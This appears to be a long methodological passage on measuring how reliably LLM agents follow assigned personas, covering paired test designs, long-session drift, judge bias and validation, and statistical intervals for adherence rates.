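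The persona prompt describes a trait, the behaviour it leads to and how that behaviour appears in the game. For a nervous player, these might be "high neuroticism", "worries aloud" and "gets flustered when accused". The High Neuroticism persona increased nervousness in all five model families the benchmark tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI. The increases ranged from 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, so this trait persisted under pressure.

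The evidence for the personas as a whole is weaker. For 46 combinations of persona and measured dimension, the effect had the same direction in all five families, but only 67 of 102 advance predictions were correct. Two independent methods for identifying the persona agreed 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The researchers also examined 697 records of the models' written reasoning and found some signs of the persona that did not appear in what the agents said to other players. This differs from suppression in a paired test. An agent with a calm persona should sound calm, but one with a nervous persona may sound calm to avoid elimination. Nervous people do this too, so the tester has to decide in advance whether hiding the trait counts as a failure. It does if the trait needs to be visible to others, but it may not if the aim is to simulate how nervous people play.

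Under threat of elimination, an agent hiding its nervous persona may say exactly the same things as an agent with a calm persona. To tell them apart, the tester needs a version of the game with the same players and discussion but no eliminations. There, the nervous persona should sound nervous again and the calm one should still sound calm. The agent's written reasoning can support the interpretation that it was hiding its nervousness, but the model generates that reasoning too, so it doesn't prove why the agent spoke as it did.

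Both the nervous and the calm personas should play both the calm and the dangerous games, because danger can make any persona sound nervous. Suppose the nervous personas sound nervous in 80% of calm games and 90% of dangerous ones, and the calm personas in 10% and 50%. The discrimination score falls from 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70 to 0.90 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.40, so the persona makes less difference under pressure. A tester who looked only at the nervous personas would wrongly conclude that pressure strengthened the trait.

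### Long agent tasks

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested whether models keep their default assistant manner, rather than an assigned persona, in real coding sessions, which can run for thousands of steps. They copied a session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked the model unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. After meaningless filler text of the same length, a model might say it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python. This comparison separates the effect of the session's content from that of its length.

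After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points less assistant-like on a scale from 0 to 3 than after the filler. Across 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. Compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session to save space, made almost no difference. In September 2026 tests of newer models, Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed. These sizes are uncertain, because in the 57-session study the average change was positive according to some of the five judge models and negative according to others.

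*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a study of agents' goals, also found that many agents drifted under pressure from their accumulated context, although most did very well on single-turn benchmarks.

An agent can lose its persona because of a software fault rather than a failure of the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated a Claude Opus 4.5 agent called Paul that began to refer to Paul as someone else. This happened because the software sent the persona only on the first turn of each session. In an experiment that reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the persona every turn. A single automated check-in was enough to trigger the problem, although the initial suspicion was that regular check-ins had gradually displaced the persona.

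The fault was easy to miss because some agents returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them. But when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 such agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 whose persona had been present throughout. Testers should therefore check what the software sent the model on every turn before attributing drift to the model.

### A worked test schedule

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a terse customer stays terse in a support chat about a faulty router. Terse again means at most 20 words per reply, and verbose more than 100. The tester runs matched terse and verbose personas, as well as an agent with no persona, through two versions of the chat:

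| Agent's replies | Calm version | Pressured version |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions |
| 5–12 | Ordinary questions | Support worker complains about the length of the replies |
| 13–20 | Ordinary questions | Support worker threatens to close the case unless the length changes |
| 21–24 | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions |

The support worker asks terse customers for longer replies and verbose customers for shorter ones. The no-persona agent gets only the calm version, which shows how default behaviour changes over time.

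The tester measures the trait before the chat starts and after replies 4, 12, 20 and 24. Each time, the tester asks the same three questions, such as "What have you tried so far?", each in a separate copy of the conversation. A customer could answer these in a few words or at length. The tester adds no new demand about length, so the answers show whether the earlier pressure has carried over.

The tester also sets the rules for drift in advance:

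- **Drift over time:** in the calm version, an arm's success rate is at least 20 percentage points below its starting rate at two checkpoints in a row.
- **Lasting drift from pressure:** after reply 24, the success rate in the pressured version is at least 20 points below the rate in the calm version.

In both cases, the 95% interval for the difference must exclude zero. The 20-point limit is a judgment about how much loss matters for the product. For a trait with a numerical score, the tester could instead set the limit at the standard deviation between conversations at the first checkpoint, as Leins and colleagues did. Their limit was about 4.3 points out of 54.

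Suppose terse personas start with a 90% success rate. In the calm version, the rate is 85% after replies 20 and 24, a 5-point loss that is too small to count as drift. In the pressured version, it falls to 50% after reply 20, 35 points below the calm rate, but recovers to 80% after reply 24, only 5 points below. The customers therefore gave in temporarily. If the pressured rate had stayed at 50%, the tester would record lasting drift, and could compare the length of the customers' answers with those of the no-persona agent to see whether the customers had returned to the model's default.

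## Deciding whether the trait was shown: questionnaires, rules and judges

Testers can score a simulated customer's terseness just by counting words, but they can't score rudeness or caution that way. They can ask the agent about itself, have a program check what the agent did, or have a judge read the record of the trial. Each method is prone to different errors, which directly affect the adherence rate.

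### Self-reports and behaviour

Questionnaires are cheap, and an agent's answers usually match its persona. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether behaviour matches the answers. They gave 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, meaning self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

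- **Risk-taking:** decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- **Social bias:** match names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** answer factual questions and state a confidence, then state it again on review. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
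- **Sycophancy:** answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user has taken the other side.

Human studies suggest whether each trait should increase or decrease each behaviour. People with more self-regulation, for example, tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched it somewhat more often, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

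The researchers then gave models either an agreeable persona or a default prompt, and measured how well each score predicted which one a model had. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. A persona with high self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers, but none of the three wordings of that persona had a significant effect on risk-taking.

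These results show that a tester can't use a questionnaire as a substitute for watching the agent act, but they don't show that personas leave behaviour unchanged. The sycophancy task may have been a poor test of agreeableness, because an agreeable person can be kind without giving up a moral judgment. The comparison was also with the default rather than a disagreeable persona, which left little room for change if the models were already agreeable. *The Personality Illusion* also tested only non-reasoning models, which are now old. In the refund negotiation described earlier, agreeable buyers gave up far more money than disagreeable ones.

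### Checking that the persona reached the model

Questionnaires are still useful for the more basic check of whether an agent correctly reports its persona's details. Li and colleagues' MatrAIx application studies ran simulated users through eight product tasks. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave their persona's correct age bracket only about as often as chance, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave it correctly.

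The appendix that reports this result doesn't explain it. The models were probably able to give the right age, since copying it from a profile is easy. The software may have left the age out of the prompt in two of the runs, someone may have matched the answers with the wrong persona files, or the two models may have declined to adopt an age. Only the last would be a failure of adherence.

Other results from the same studies are consistent with a set-up problem. In a survey about annual checkups, only Haiku 4.5 of the three models gave answers that differed significantly by age bracket. In a meal-planning task, the personas recorded for GPT 5.5 agreed with the planned list for only 43 of 370 matched identifiers, so Li and colleagues didn't interpret the comparison between GPT 5.5 and the other models. But the personas can't have been missing from every task, because the declared level of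 trust affected all three models' answers in another chat task.

Li and colleagues also checked whether two models playing the same persona gave the same answers. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement *p*ₒ for the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The correction matters when one answer is very common. If two models each answer "yes" 90% of the time at random, they agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, but κ is 0. Across 88 answer fields, the median κ between GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.000. The two models agreed at least half the time on 56 fields, but κ was below 0.1 on 48 of them. Most of their agreement therefore came from giving every persona the same popular answers. A low κ doesn't prove that either model ignored its personas, because two models can follow the same persona in different ways.

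The Candy Land price survey had about 1,000 shoppers per model, but a large sample helps little when everyone gives the same answer. GPT 5.5's shoppers hesitated at the new price 98.3% of the time, Haiku 4.5's 83.3% and Opus 4.8's 27.0%. Whether the persona was cost-sensitive or preferred premium products had no detectable effect with any model. On the price-versus-quality question, every shopper played by GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.8 chose "balance", as did 98.4% of Haiku 4.5's. Haiku 4.5 had reported its shoppers' ages perfectly, so an agent can have access to its persona and still not use it.

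An agent's stated reason for a choice is also a self-report. In a task with the Apple News app, agents browsed a subscription service and decided whether to pay for it. For each model, 23 of 24 explanations mentioned something specific to the persona, such as the lack of Portuguese-language news. This is good evidence that the personas influenced what the models wrote in that task. It is weaker evidence that the personas determined the decisions, because an agent can write a fitting explanation for a choice it would have made without the persona. For example, both subscribers and non-subscribers mentioned the price.

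Before scoring behaviour, the tester should save the exact prompt the model received and ask the agent for a few facts from different parts of its profile. A short check is enough to catch a total failure to deliver the profiles. If ten agents guessed at random among six age brackets, all ten would be right only about once in 60 million tries. The tester should ask these questions in a separate copy of the trial, as with checks for drift.

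### Rules on recorded actions

When the trait shows in an action, a program can check it directly. In AgentPersonaBench, 3,033 of the 3,865 checks (78.5%) are rules that read the selected options, the submitted order or the saved file. The same file always gets the same verdict, and anyone who disagrees can inspect the rule.

An agent can satisfy a rule without showing the trait. A rule that checks a shopping basket only for animal products would pass an agent that ordered nothing. For this reason, the reviewers in Huang and colleagues' study tried empty submissions on candidate tasks. A rule can also fail an agent that did show the trait. Python comments start with #, but a program that counted every # would also count the one in the colour code "#ff0000" and fail an agent that had written no comments.

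The tester also has to decide in advance which record counts. Otherwise, they could choose whichever one gave the better result. In a MatrAIx task about stocks, two output files recorded each agent's opinion, and they disagreed in seven of about 60 trials. Li and colleagues used the file that the task had specified in advance.

Huang and colleagues used a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the other 832 checks, where the evidence was open-ended text. To see whether the judge caused the differences between models, they separated tasks scored only by rules from tasks scored only by the judge. GPT-6 Sol led GPT-6 Luna by 17.7 points on the 1,905 rule-only tasks and by 11.4 points on the 546 judge-only tasks. For a pair of GPT-5.6 models, the gap was 13.0 points with rules and 19.4 with the judge.

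The stronger model in each pair ranked higher whether a rule or the judge scored the trials, so the judge alone didn't create the ranking. But this doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were correct, because the rules and the judge scored different tasks. A more direct test would have the judge score trials that a rule had already scored, such as the restaurant orders, and count the disagreements.

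Open-ended text comes mainly from the chats, where most models also did worst, so some of the drop could come from a strict judge rather than the agents. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with people, and it was also one of the models under test.

### What the judge should see

In the 400-trial MatrAIx probe, the judge saw each trial's record and the persona's declared value. Knowing the declared value can influence the verdict when the behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose an agent writes a 60-word reply whatever its persona. The judge may find that reply detailed enough for a verbose persona and short enough for a terse one. The agent then succeeds in both arms and gets a discrimination score of 1, although it ignored its persona.

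A milder bias also distorts the score. Suppose the judge passes 95% of real successes and 30% of real failures, and the agent is always polite. All the agent's trials in the positive arm are real successes, so 95% pass. All its trials in the negative arm are real failures, but 30% still pass. The discrimination score is 0.95 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.25 when it should be 0.

To avoid this, the tester can hide the persona from the judge, have it name the pole it sees and compare that label with the persona afterwards. The observers in the ADHD study worked in this way. Suppose a blind judge labels a polite email "polite" with probability *h* and a rude one "polite" with probability *g*. If *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the true shares of polite emails in the positive and negative arms, the difference the judge measures is:

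[*hq*₊ + *g*(1 − *q*₊)] − [*hq*₋ + *g*(1 − *q*₋)] = (*h* − *g*)(*q*₊ − *q*₋)

If the agent ignores its persona, *q*₊ equals *q*₋ and the expected difference is 0, however poor the judge is. The judge's mistakes can make a real difference look smaller. With *h* = 0.95 and *g* = 0.30, for example, a true difference of 0.60 would appear as 0.39.

Comparing the two arms works only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both. It may not if a record reveals the persona, for instance because the agent writes "as a blunt person" or the system prompt is included. The tester should remove the system prompt, and also the self-descriptions if the aim is to measure behaviour. The judge still needs to see the task, because whether "No" is rude depends on the question.

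The judge should choose between the trait's two poles, shown in random order, with "neither" and "not enough evidence" also available. Otherwise it has to guess when the record is too short. This happened in the MatrAIx website tasks, where the judge could only answer yes or no, although agents often stopped before the trait had much chance to show.

### How well judges recognise a persona

In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested judges on three sets of dialogue responses. In the easiest set, the judge scores the same response twice, once with the profile it was written for and once with the opposite profile. A response full of creative ideas should score higher with a high-openness profile than with a low-openness one.

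The hard set contains near misses. In one example, a friend congratulates an author on finishing a book. The reply for an agreeable author is full of gratitude, while the reply for an extravert proposes dinner and drinks that night. The judge has to score the grateful reply higher when given the agreeable profile than when given another trait's profile. Given the agreeable profile, it also has to score the grateful reply above the extravert's. The third set uses characters such as Pinocchio, with one reply that fits the character and several that don't.

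Most judges gave a single consistency score from 1 to 5. The researchers compared this with their own method, PRISM, which asks about three aspects of the response separately:

- task framing, or what the response is trying to do
- interpersonal stance, or how it treats the other person
- linguistic style

For each aspect, the model chooses among a description that fits the persona, one that is mixed or unclear, and one that doesn't fit. For an agreeable persona, the options for stance range from warm and accommodating to blunt. PRISM scales the model's probabilities for the three options so that they add up to 1, then averages the probability of the fitting option over the three aspects. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

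The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct combination of profile and response scored higher than every alternative. The human figures come from three graduate students who rated 50 groups from each set.

| Evaluator | Opposite profiles | Near misses | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, single score | 55.2 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3 | 60.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5, single score | 77.8 | 36.5 | 49.3 |
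| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single score | 94.9 | 40.9 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.4, single score | 97.0 | 44.6 | 69.0 |
| People, single score | 98.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

A paired test requires a judge that can tell a persona from its opposite. A strong model can do this reliably, but a small one often can't. The study's second measure counts ties as half, so ties can be separated from wrong choices. Llama 3.1 gave a profile and its opposite the same score in about 31% of cases and preferred the wrong one in about 14%. GPT-5.4 tied in 3% and never preferred the wrong one.

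PRISM's advantage over GPT-5.4 on near misses is smaller than it appears in the table, which counts ties as failures. Scores from 1 to 5 often tie, while PRISM's finely graded scores almost never do. When ties count as half, PRISM with Qwen2.5 gets 80.9% of the near-miss comparisons right and GPT-5.4 gets 78.9%. Adherence tests also need one cutoff for all trials, so fitting responses should score higher than unfitting ones across the whole set. On that measure, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead, with 78.0% against PRISM's 76.0%. PRISM still clearly improves on a single score from the same Qwen2.5 model, which gets 68.6%.

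PRISM is also only partly blind. The options for the Big Five profiles describe behaviours without marking which one the persona declared, but for the characters, the fitting option refers to "the profile's" orientation, which points to the expected answer. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so it is easiest to use with open models.

Some of the judges' errors on near misses may come from the test itself. The "correct" answer is the trait the response was written to show, but a response written to show extraversion can also show gratitude. People chose the intended combination in only 75% of these groups, and their ratings agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's α of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge can't do much better than that on traits that people confuse.

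Asking about each aspect separately also lets the tester compare the scores with human judgements. In a second human study, annotators labelled 450 responses on the three aspects. They had also marked PRISM's lowest-scoring aspect as a violation in 63.3% to 75.3% of cases, depending on the set. Single-score results shifted noticeably when Li, Wei and colleagues changed the scale from five points to seven. A tester should therefore keep the judge's instructions and scale fixed when comparing agents.

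### When a model judges itself

In the MatrAIx probe, Claude Opus 4.8 judged both its own trials and GPT-5.6 Sol's, without human labels. A model that mistakes brisk for rude when writing an email may make the same mistake when judging it. A judge may also favour text in its own style. Some of the 12-point gap between the two models could come from such a preference, although it would hardly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed to ramble in all 20 trials.

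Li and colleagues reply that the judge had to quote behaviour verbatim for every verdict. The quotations make the verdicts easier to check but don't show whether the judge overlooked contrary evidence elsewhere in the record, or whether it classified borderline cases as people would. The published examples come from the survey, where the contrast is clearest, but half of Opus 4.8's failures occurred on the desktop.

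They also point to a study with human raters, but acknowledge that it concerned a different task. Six people and two models rated how accurately personas had been extracted from source texts. Claude Opus 4.8 was within one point of the average human score in 93.8% of comparisons. But 84.7% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so a judge that always answered 4 would also have been within one point most of the time.

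A second judge from another developer would show whether the verdicts depend on the choice of model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to score how evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous a response was. They repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compared the main judge with human ratings, finding high agreement. However, they chose impoliteness partly because it is easy to evaluate without ambiguity, and agreement on open hostility doesn't show that a judge can recognise subtler cases, such as a slightly curt email.

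Two judges can also share a mistake, so agreement between them can't replace human labels.

### Validating a judge on a labelled sample

A tester can measure the judge's errors with a few hundred human labels:

1. Write a short guide with examples of each pole, "neither" and "not enough evidence".
2. Sample trials from both arms and every setting. Include many that the judge failed, because a random sample from a successful agent contains few failures.
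3. Have at least two people label each trial without seeing the persona, the arm or the judge's verdict.
4. Compare the people with one another. If they often disagree, the definition of the trait needs work before anyone can evaluate the judge.
5. Settle the disagreements, then compare the judge with the agreed labels separately in each arm.
6. Correct the success rates for the judge's errors. If the errors are too large, change the judge's instructions and test it on new trials, since it may do well on the old ones only because the tester adjusted it to them.
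7. Repeat the check for a new trait, setting or agent model.

The overall agreement rate is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. In a run with a 91.5% success rate, a judge that passed every trial would agree with a perfect one 91.5% of the time, but its κ would be 0. Running the judge twice on the same records also helps, because it shows how many verdicts change by chance.

Suppose a tester runs 500 trials with polite personas and 500 with rude ones. The judge, given the declared value, passes 82% of the polite arm and 56% of the rude arm. The discrimination score is 0.82 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.38. The tester then randomly picks 50 passed and 50 failed trials from each arm and has people label all 200.

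| | Polite personas | Rude personas |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's success rate | 82% | 56% |
| Passed trials that people also passed | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Failed trials that people passed | 11 of 50 (22%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Corrected success rate | 79.4% | 39.8% |

The corrected rate adds the judge's confirmed successes to the successes it missed:

- Polite personas: 0.82 × 0.92 + 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.794
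- Rude personas: 0.56 × 0.68 + 0.44 × 0.04 = 0.398

The correction barely changes the polite arm, where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In the rude arm, most of the agents' emails were not rude, so there were many more failures for the judge to pass by mistake. The discrimination score falls from 0.38 to 0.19. Uncertainty from the small number of labels alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.29, so the personas had some effect, but less than the uncorrected score indicated.

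## How many trials to run and how to report the rate

An adherence rate based on a few trials can be far from the rate that thousands of trials would give. An agent that follows its persona 70% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in all five trials of an arm, in which case the tester would report 100%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments.

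### The Wilson interval

The usual interval for a success rate *p* in *n* trials is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It fails badly in small samples. Five successes in five trials give an interval from 100% to 100%, and four in five give one from 45% to 115%.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate π that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one that π itself implies:

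|*p* − π| ≤ 1.96 × √(π(1 − π)/*n*)

With five successes in five trials, *p* is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − π gives 1 − π ≤ 3.84π/5, so π is at least 5/8.84, or 57%. The general solution, with *z* = 1.96, is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four successes in five trials, this is (1.184 ± 0.520)/1.768, or 38% to 96%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
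|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 to 43% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38 to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57 to 100% |
| 366 of 400 | 91.5% | 88 to 94% |

Five successes in a row are compatible with a true rate of 60%. An agent that never fails needs 35 trials before the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval reaches 90%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true rates. The usual 95% interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one performed well at every sample size, and they recommend either. With 400 trials the choice hardly matters, since the usual formula gives 89% to 94% for the last row of the table.

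The discrimination score also needs an interval. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe builds one from the Wilson limits of the two arms. If *l*₊ and *l*₋ are the lower limits for the positive and negative arms, the lower limit for *D* is:

*D* − √((*p*₊ − *l*₊)² + (*p*₋ − *l*₋)²)

The upper limit uses the upper Wilson limits in the same way. A cell with five successes in each arm has a perfect *D* of 1, but its interval runs from 0.39 to 1.

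### What the four-of-five rule can detect

In the 400-trial probe, Li and colleagues called a cell strong if at least four of the five trials succeeded in each arm. Suppose the true rate is 80% in both arms. The chance of at least four successes in one arm is:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.737

The chance of this in both arms is 0.737², or 54%. The rule therefore rejects a trait with an 80% adherence rate almost half the time.

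| True rate in each arm | Chance that the cell is strong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 11% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 96% |

The number of strong cells is also only weak evidence that some traits are harder than others. If every cell had a true rate of 91.5%, about 35 of the 40 would be strong on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had 33, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The worst cells are more informative. None of the five rude personas was rude on the desktop, which would happen about four times in a million if the true rate were 91.5%. Five trials are enough to find a trait that almost always fails, but not to distinguish a good result from a very good one.

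### Telling 80% from 90%

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one agent's adherence rate is higher than another's, and the true rates are 90% and 80%. With *n* independent trials per agent, the standard error of the difference is:

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/*n*) = √(0.25/*n*)

To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference of 0.10 must equal 2.80 standard errors:

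0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.25/*n*), so *n* = 2.80² × 0.25/0.10² = 196

About 200 trials per agent are therefore enough. To compare the agents separately on expression and suppression, the tester needs about 200 trials per agent in each arm. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. For example, telling 85% from 90% takes about 680 per agent.

Running both agents on the same personas and tasks can reduce the number of trials needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then averaging the differences, because the difficulty that a question poses for both models then cancels out. If the two agents' results had a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the calculation above would fall from 0.25 to 0.13, and about 100 shared trials would be enough.

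### Trials that share a persona or a task

These formulas assume that trials are independent. If a tester gives 20 personas ten tasks each, the 200 trials may not be independent. A persona with a confusing profile may fail all ten tasks, and every persona that attempts an ambiguous task may fail it. In the extreme case, where each persona either always succeeds or always fails, the tester has only 20 independent results.

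Suppose the personas' individual success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 200 personas that each do one task, the standard error of the average is 3.5 percentage points. With 20 personas that each do ten tasks, it is 7.1 points, even though both designs use 200 trials. Adding personas is therefore usually better than adding trials per persona.

Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for which questions shared a passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

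One way to correct the interval is to resample whole personas instead of single trials. Huang and colleagues did this for the 140 scenarios they matched across settings, which involved 44 personas:

1. Draw 44 personas at random from the 44, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all of a persona's scenarios each time that persona is drawn.
3. Calculate the rate, or the difference between two rates, in the resulting sample.
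4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For GPT-6 Astra's 5.0-point gap between surveys and the desktop, treating the 140 scenarios as independent gives an interval of about −2 to 12 points, while resampling by persona gave a wider one of −4.0 to 15.4. Resampling by persona doesn't always widen the interval, and for the same model's gap between surveys and chats it made the interval slightly narrower.

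Resampling needs a reasonable number of personas. If a test has only five and all of them succeed, every resample also shows 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, both resampling and the standard formula for clustered data gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate worked at every sample size they tried.

Resampling by persona also leaves out the effect of shared tasks. In the 400-trial probe, the ten trials in a cell share a trait and a setting, and the failures were concentrated in a few cells. A rough correction from the published counts, grouping trials by cell, raises the standard error of the 91.5% rate from 1.4 to about 1.8 points and widens the interval to about 88% to 95%. The change is small because most cells had no failures or just one.

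### What one run can support

An agent may also behave differently when it repeats a task with the same persona. *AgentPersonaBench* bases its main results on one run per task, so Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on every task three times to measure this variation. In each setting, the standard deviation of a model's pass rate over the three runs was at most 2.0 points. The largest difference between any two runs was 4.7 points. GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-6 Luna in every setting in every run, by an average of 8.9 points in chat and 20.8 in surveys.

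Results on single tasks were less stable, with 8% to 26% of them changing between runs. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, conventionally considered moderate to substantial agreement.

GPT-6 Luna passed about 60% of chats. Two unrelated sets of results with that pass rate would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of tasks. The model's κ of 0.47 in chat means the actual agreement was 47% of the way from 52% to 100%, or about 75%.

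The overall rate can be stable even though a quarter of the chat results change, because most of the changes cancel out. If about 140 of 565 results change at random, the number that change from fail to pass will typically differ from the number that change from pass to fail by about 12, which moves the pass rate by only 2 points.

One run of a benchmark this large is enough to show that GPT-6 Sol follows its personas more often than GPT-6 Luna, but not to rank Gemini 3.8 Flash (84.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 (82.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (82.1%). *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating paired and clustered intervals, warns that in evaluations generally, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

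One run cannot show that a model always fails a particular task. That takes repeated trials, and even five failures out of five would show only that the failure rate is probably at least 57%.

The 2.0-point figure describes reruns of identical tasks, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and personas. A pass rate of 65% on 502 surveys has a 95% Wilson interval of about 61% to 69%, and the interval should be wider if the tasks share personas.

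Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, to remove variation between trials, because this can change the rate itself. Suppose an agent with a vegan persona chooses between two dishes with a single word, and picks the vegan one 70% of the time. At a temperature of zero it would pick that dish every time, and the tester would report 100% adherence for an agent that orders meat 30% of the time in ordinary use.

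### Unfinished trials

Some trials end without a result because the software crashes or runs out of time. Including or excluding them can change the pass rate more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68.2% of its 487 scored chats in *AgentPersonaBench*, but only 59.2% of the 561 it attempted. Grok 4.6 on the desktop passed 69.9% of its 662 scored tasks and 67.5% of the 686 it attempted.

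Scored trials are the right denominator for measuring how often the agent follows its persona when it finishes a task, if the unscored trials stopped for reasons unrelated to the persona, such as a server failure. Estimating how many usable results a study will produce requires dividing by all attempts instead.

If it is unknown why some chats didn't finish, the tester can calculate the lowest and highest possible pass rates. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 332 of 561 chats and left 74 unfinished. Its pass rate is 332/561 = 59.2% if all 74 are counted as failures, and (332 + 74)/561 = 72.4% if they are all counted as passes.

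Huang and colleagues report that counting unfinished tasks as failures didn't change the models' relative ranking. In a paired test, however, the two arms may lose trials at different rates. If a chat has a time limit, the most verbose personas are the most likely to exceed it, and leaving out their unfinished trials would make expression look weaker than it was. Testers should therefore report unfinished trials separately for each arm. If an agent refuses to play a rude character, testers should count the refusal as a failure, because it isn't a software fault.

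Missing answers can create a third possible denominator, besides all trials and usable trials. In a study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 played 1,000 users of a chat assistant. Of those trials, 980 were usable, but only 909 included an answer on whether the user would continue. The 132 users who would stop were 14.5% of those who answered and 13.2% of all 1,000.

### Scoring several traits at once

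Most models do worse on the multi-trait tasks in *AgentPersonaBench*. Some of the drop is unavoidable because one failed check fails the whole task. If an agent passes each check with probability *r* and the checks are independent, it passes all *k* with probability *r*ᵏ. The table compares this prediction with the published results, in percentages, using each model's single-trait rate for *r*.

| Model | One trait | Several traits | Predicted for two checks | Predicted for three checks |
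|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7 | 82.8 | 75.2 | 65.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 63.9 | 71.2 | 60.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.1 | 62.4 | 61.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.1 | 40.8 | 52.0 | 37.5 |

GPT-6 Luna's result is between the predictions for two and three independent checks, so its drop of almost 29 points may not mean that it can't handle several traits at once. GPT-6 Astra did much better than either prediction.

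The prediction depends on how many checks each task has. Huang and colleagues describe these tasks as testing three traits at a time, but the benchmark has only 3,865 checks in total. If each of the 1,288 single-trait tasks has one check, the other 1,172 average about 2.2. The prediction for GPT-6 Luna would then be around 52%, about 7 points above its actual rate.

Combining traits could cause that shortfall, or the traits in these tasks could be harder. The two groups of tasks cover different subjects. For example, 102 of the 125 tasks on learning test several traits, compared with two of the 22 on demographics.

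The average share of checks passed per task helps explain why pass rates were lower on multi-trait tasks. GPT-6 Sol passed 82.6% of single-trait tasks but passed every check in only 69.8% of multi-trait tasks. On average, it passed 82.5% of the checks in a multi-trait task, so it handled individual traits about as well in both groups. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of single-trait tasks but an average of 65.6% of the checks in multi-trait tasks, so it handled individual traits less well there. The data can't show whether this was because the traits were combined or because of which traits were chosen.

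Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to competition for the model's attention in their discussion, but in their results section they more cautiously note that this claim would require comparing single-trait and multi-trait versions of the same scenario. A tester could run three versions of the coding task, each exercising and checking only one habit, and compare the results with the version that exercises all three.

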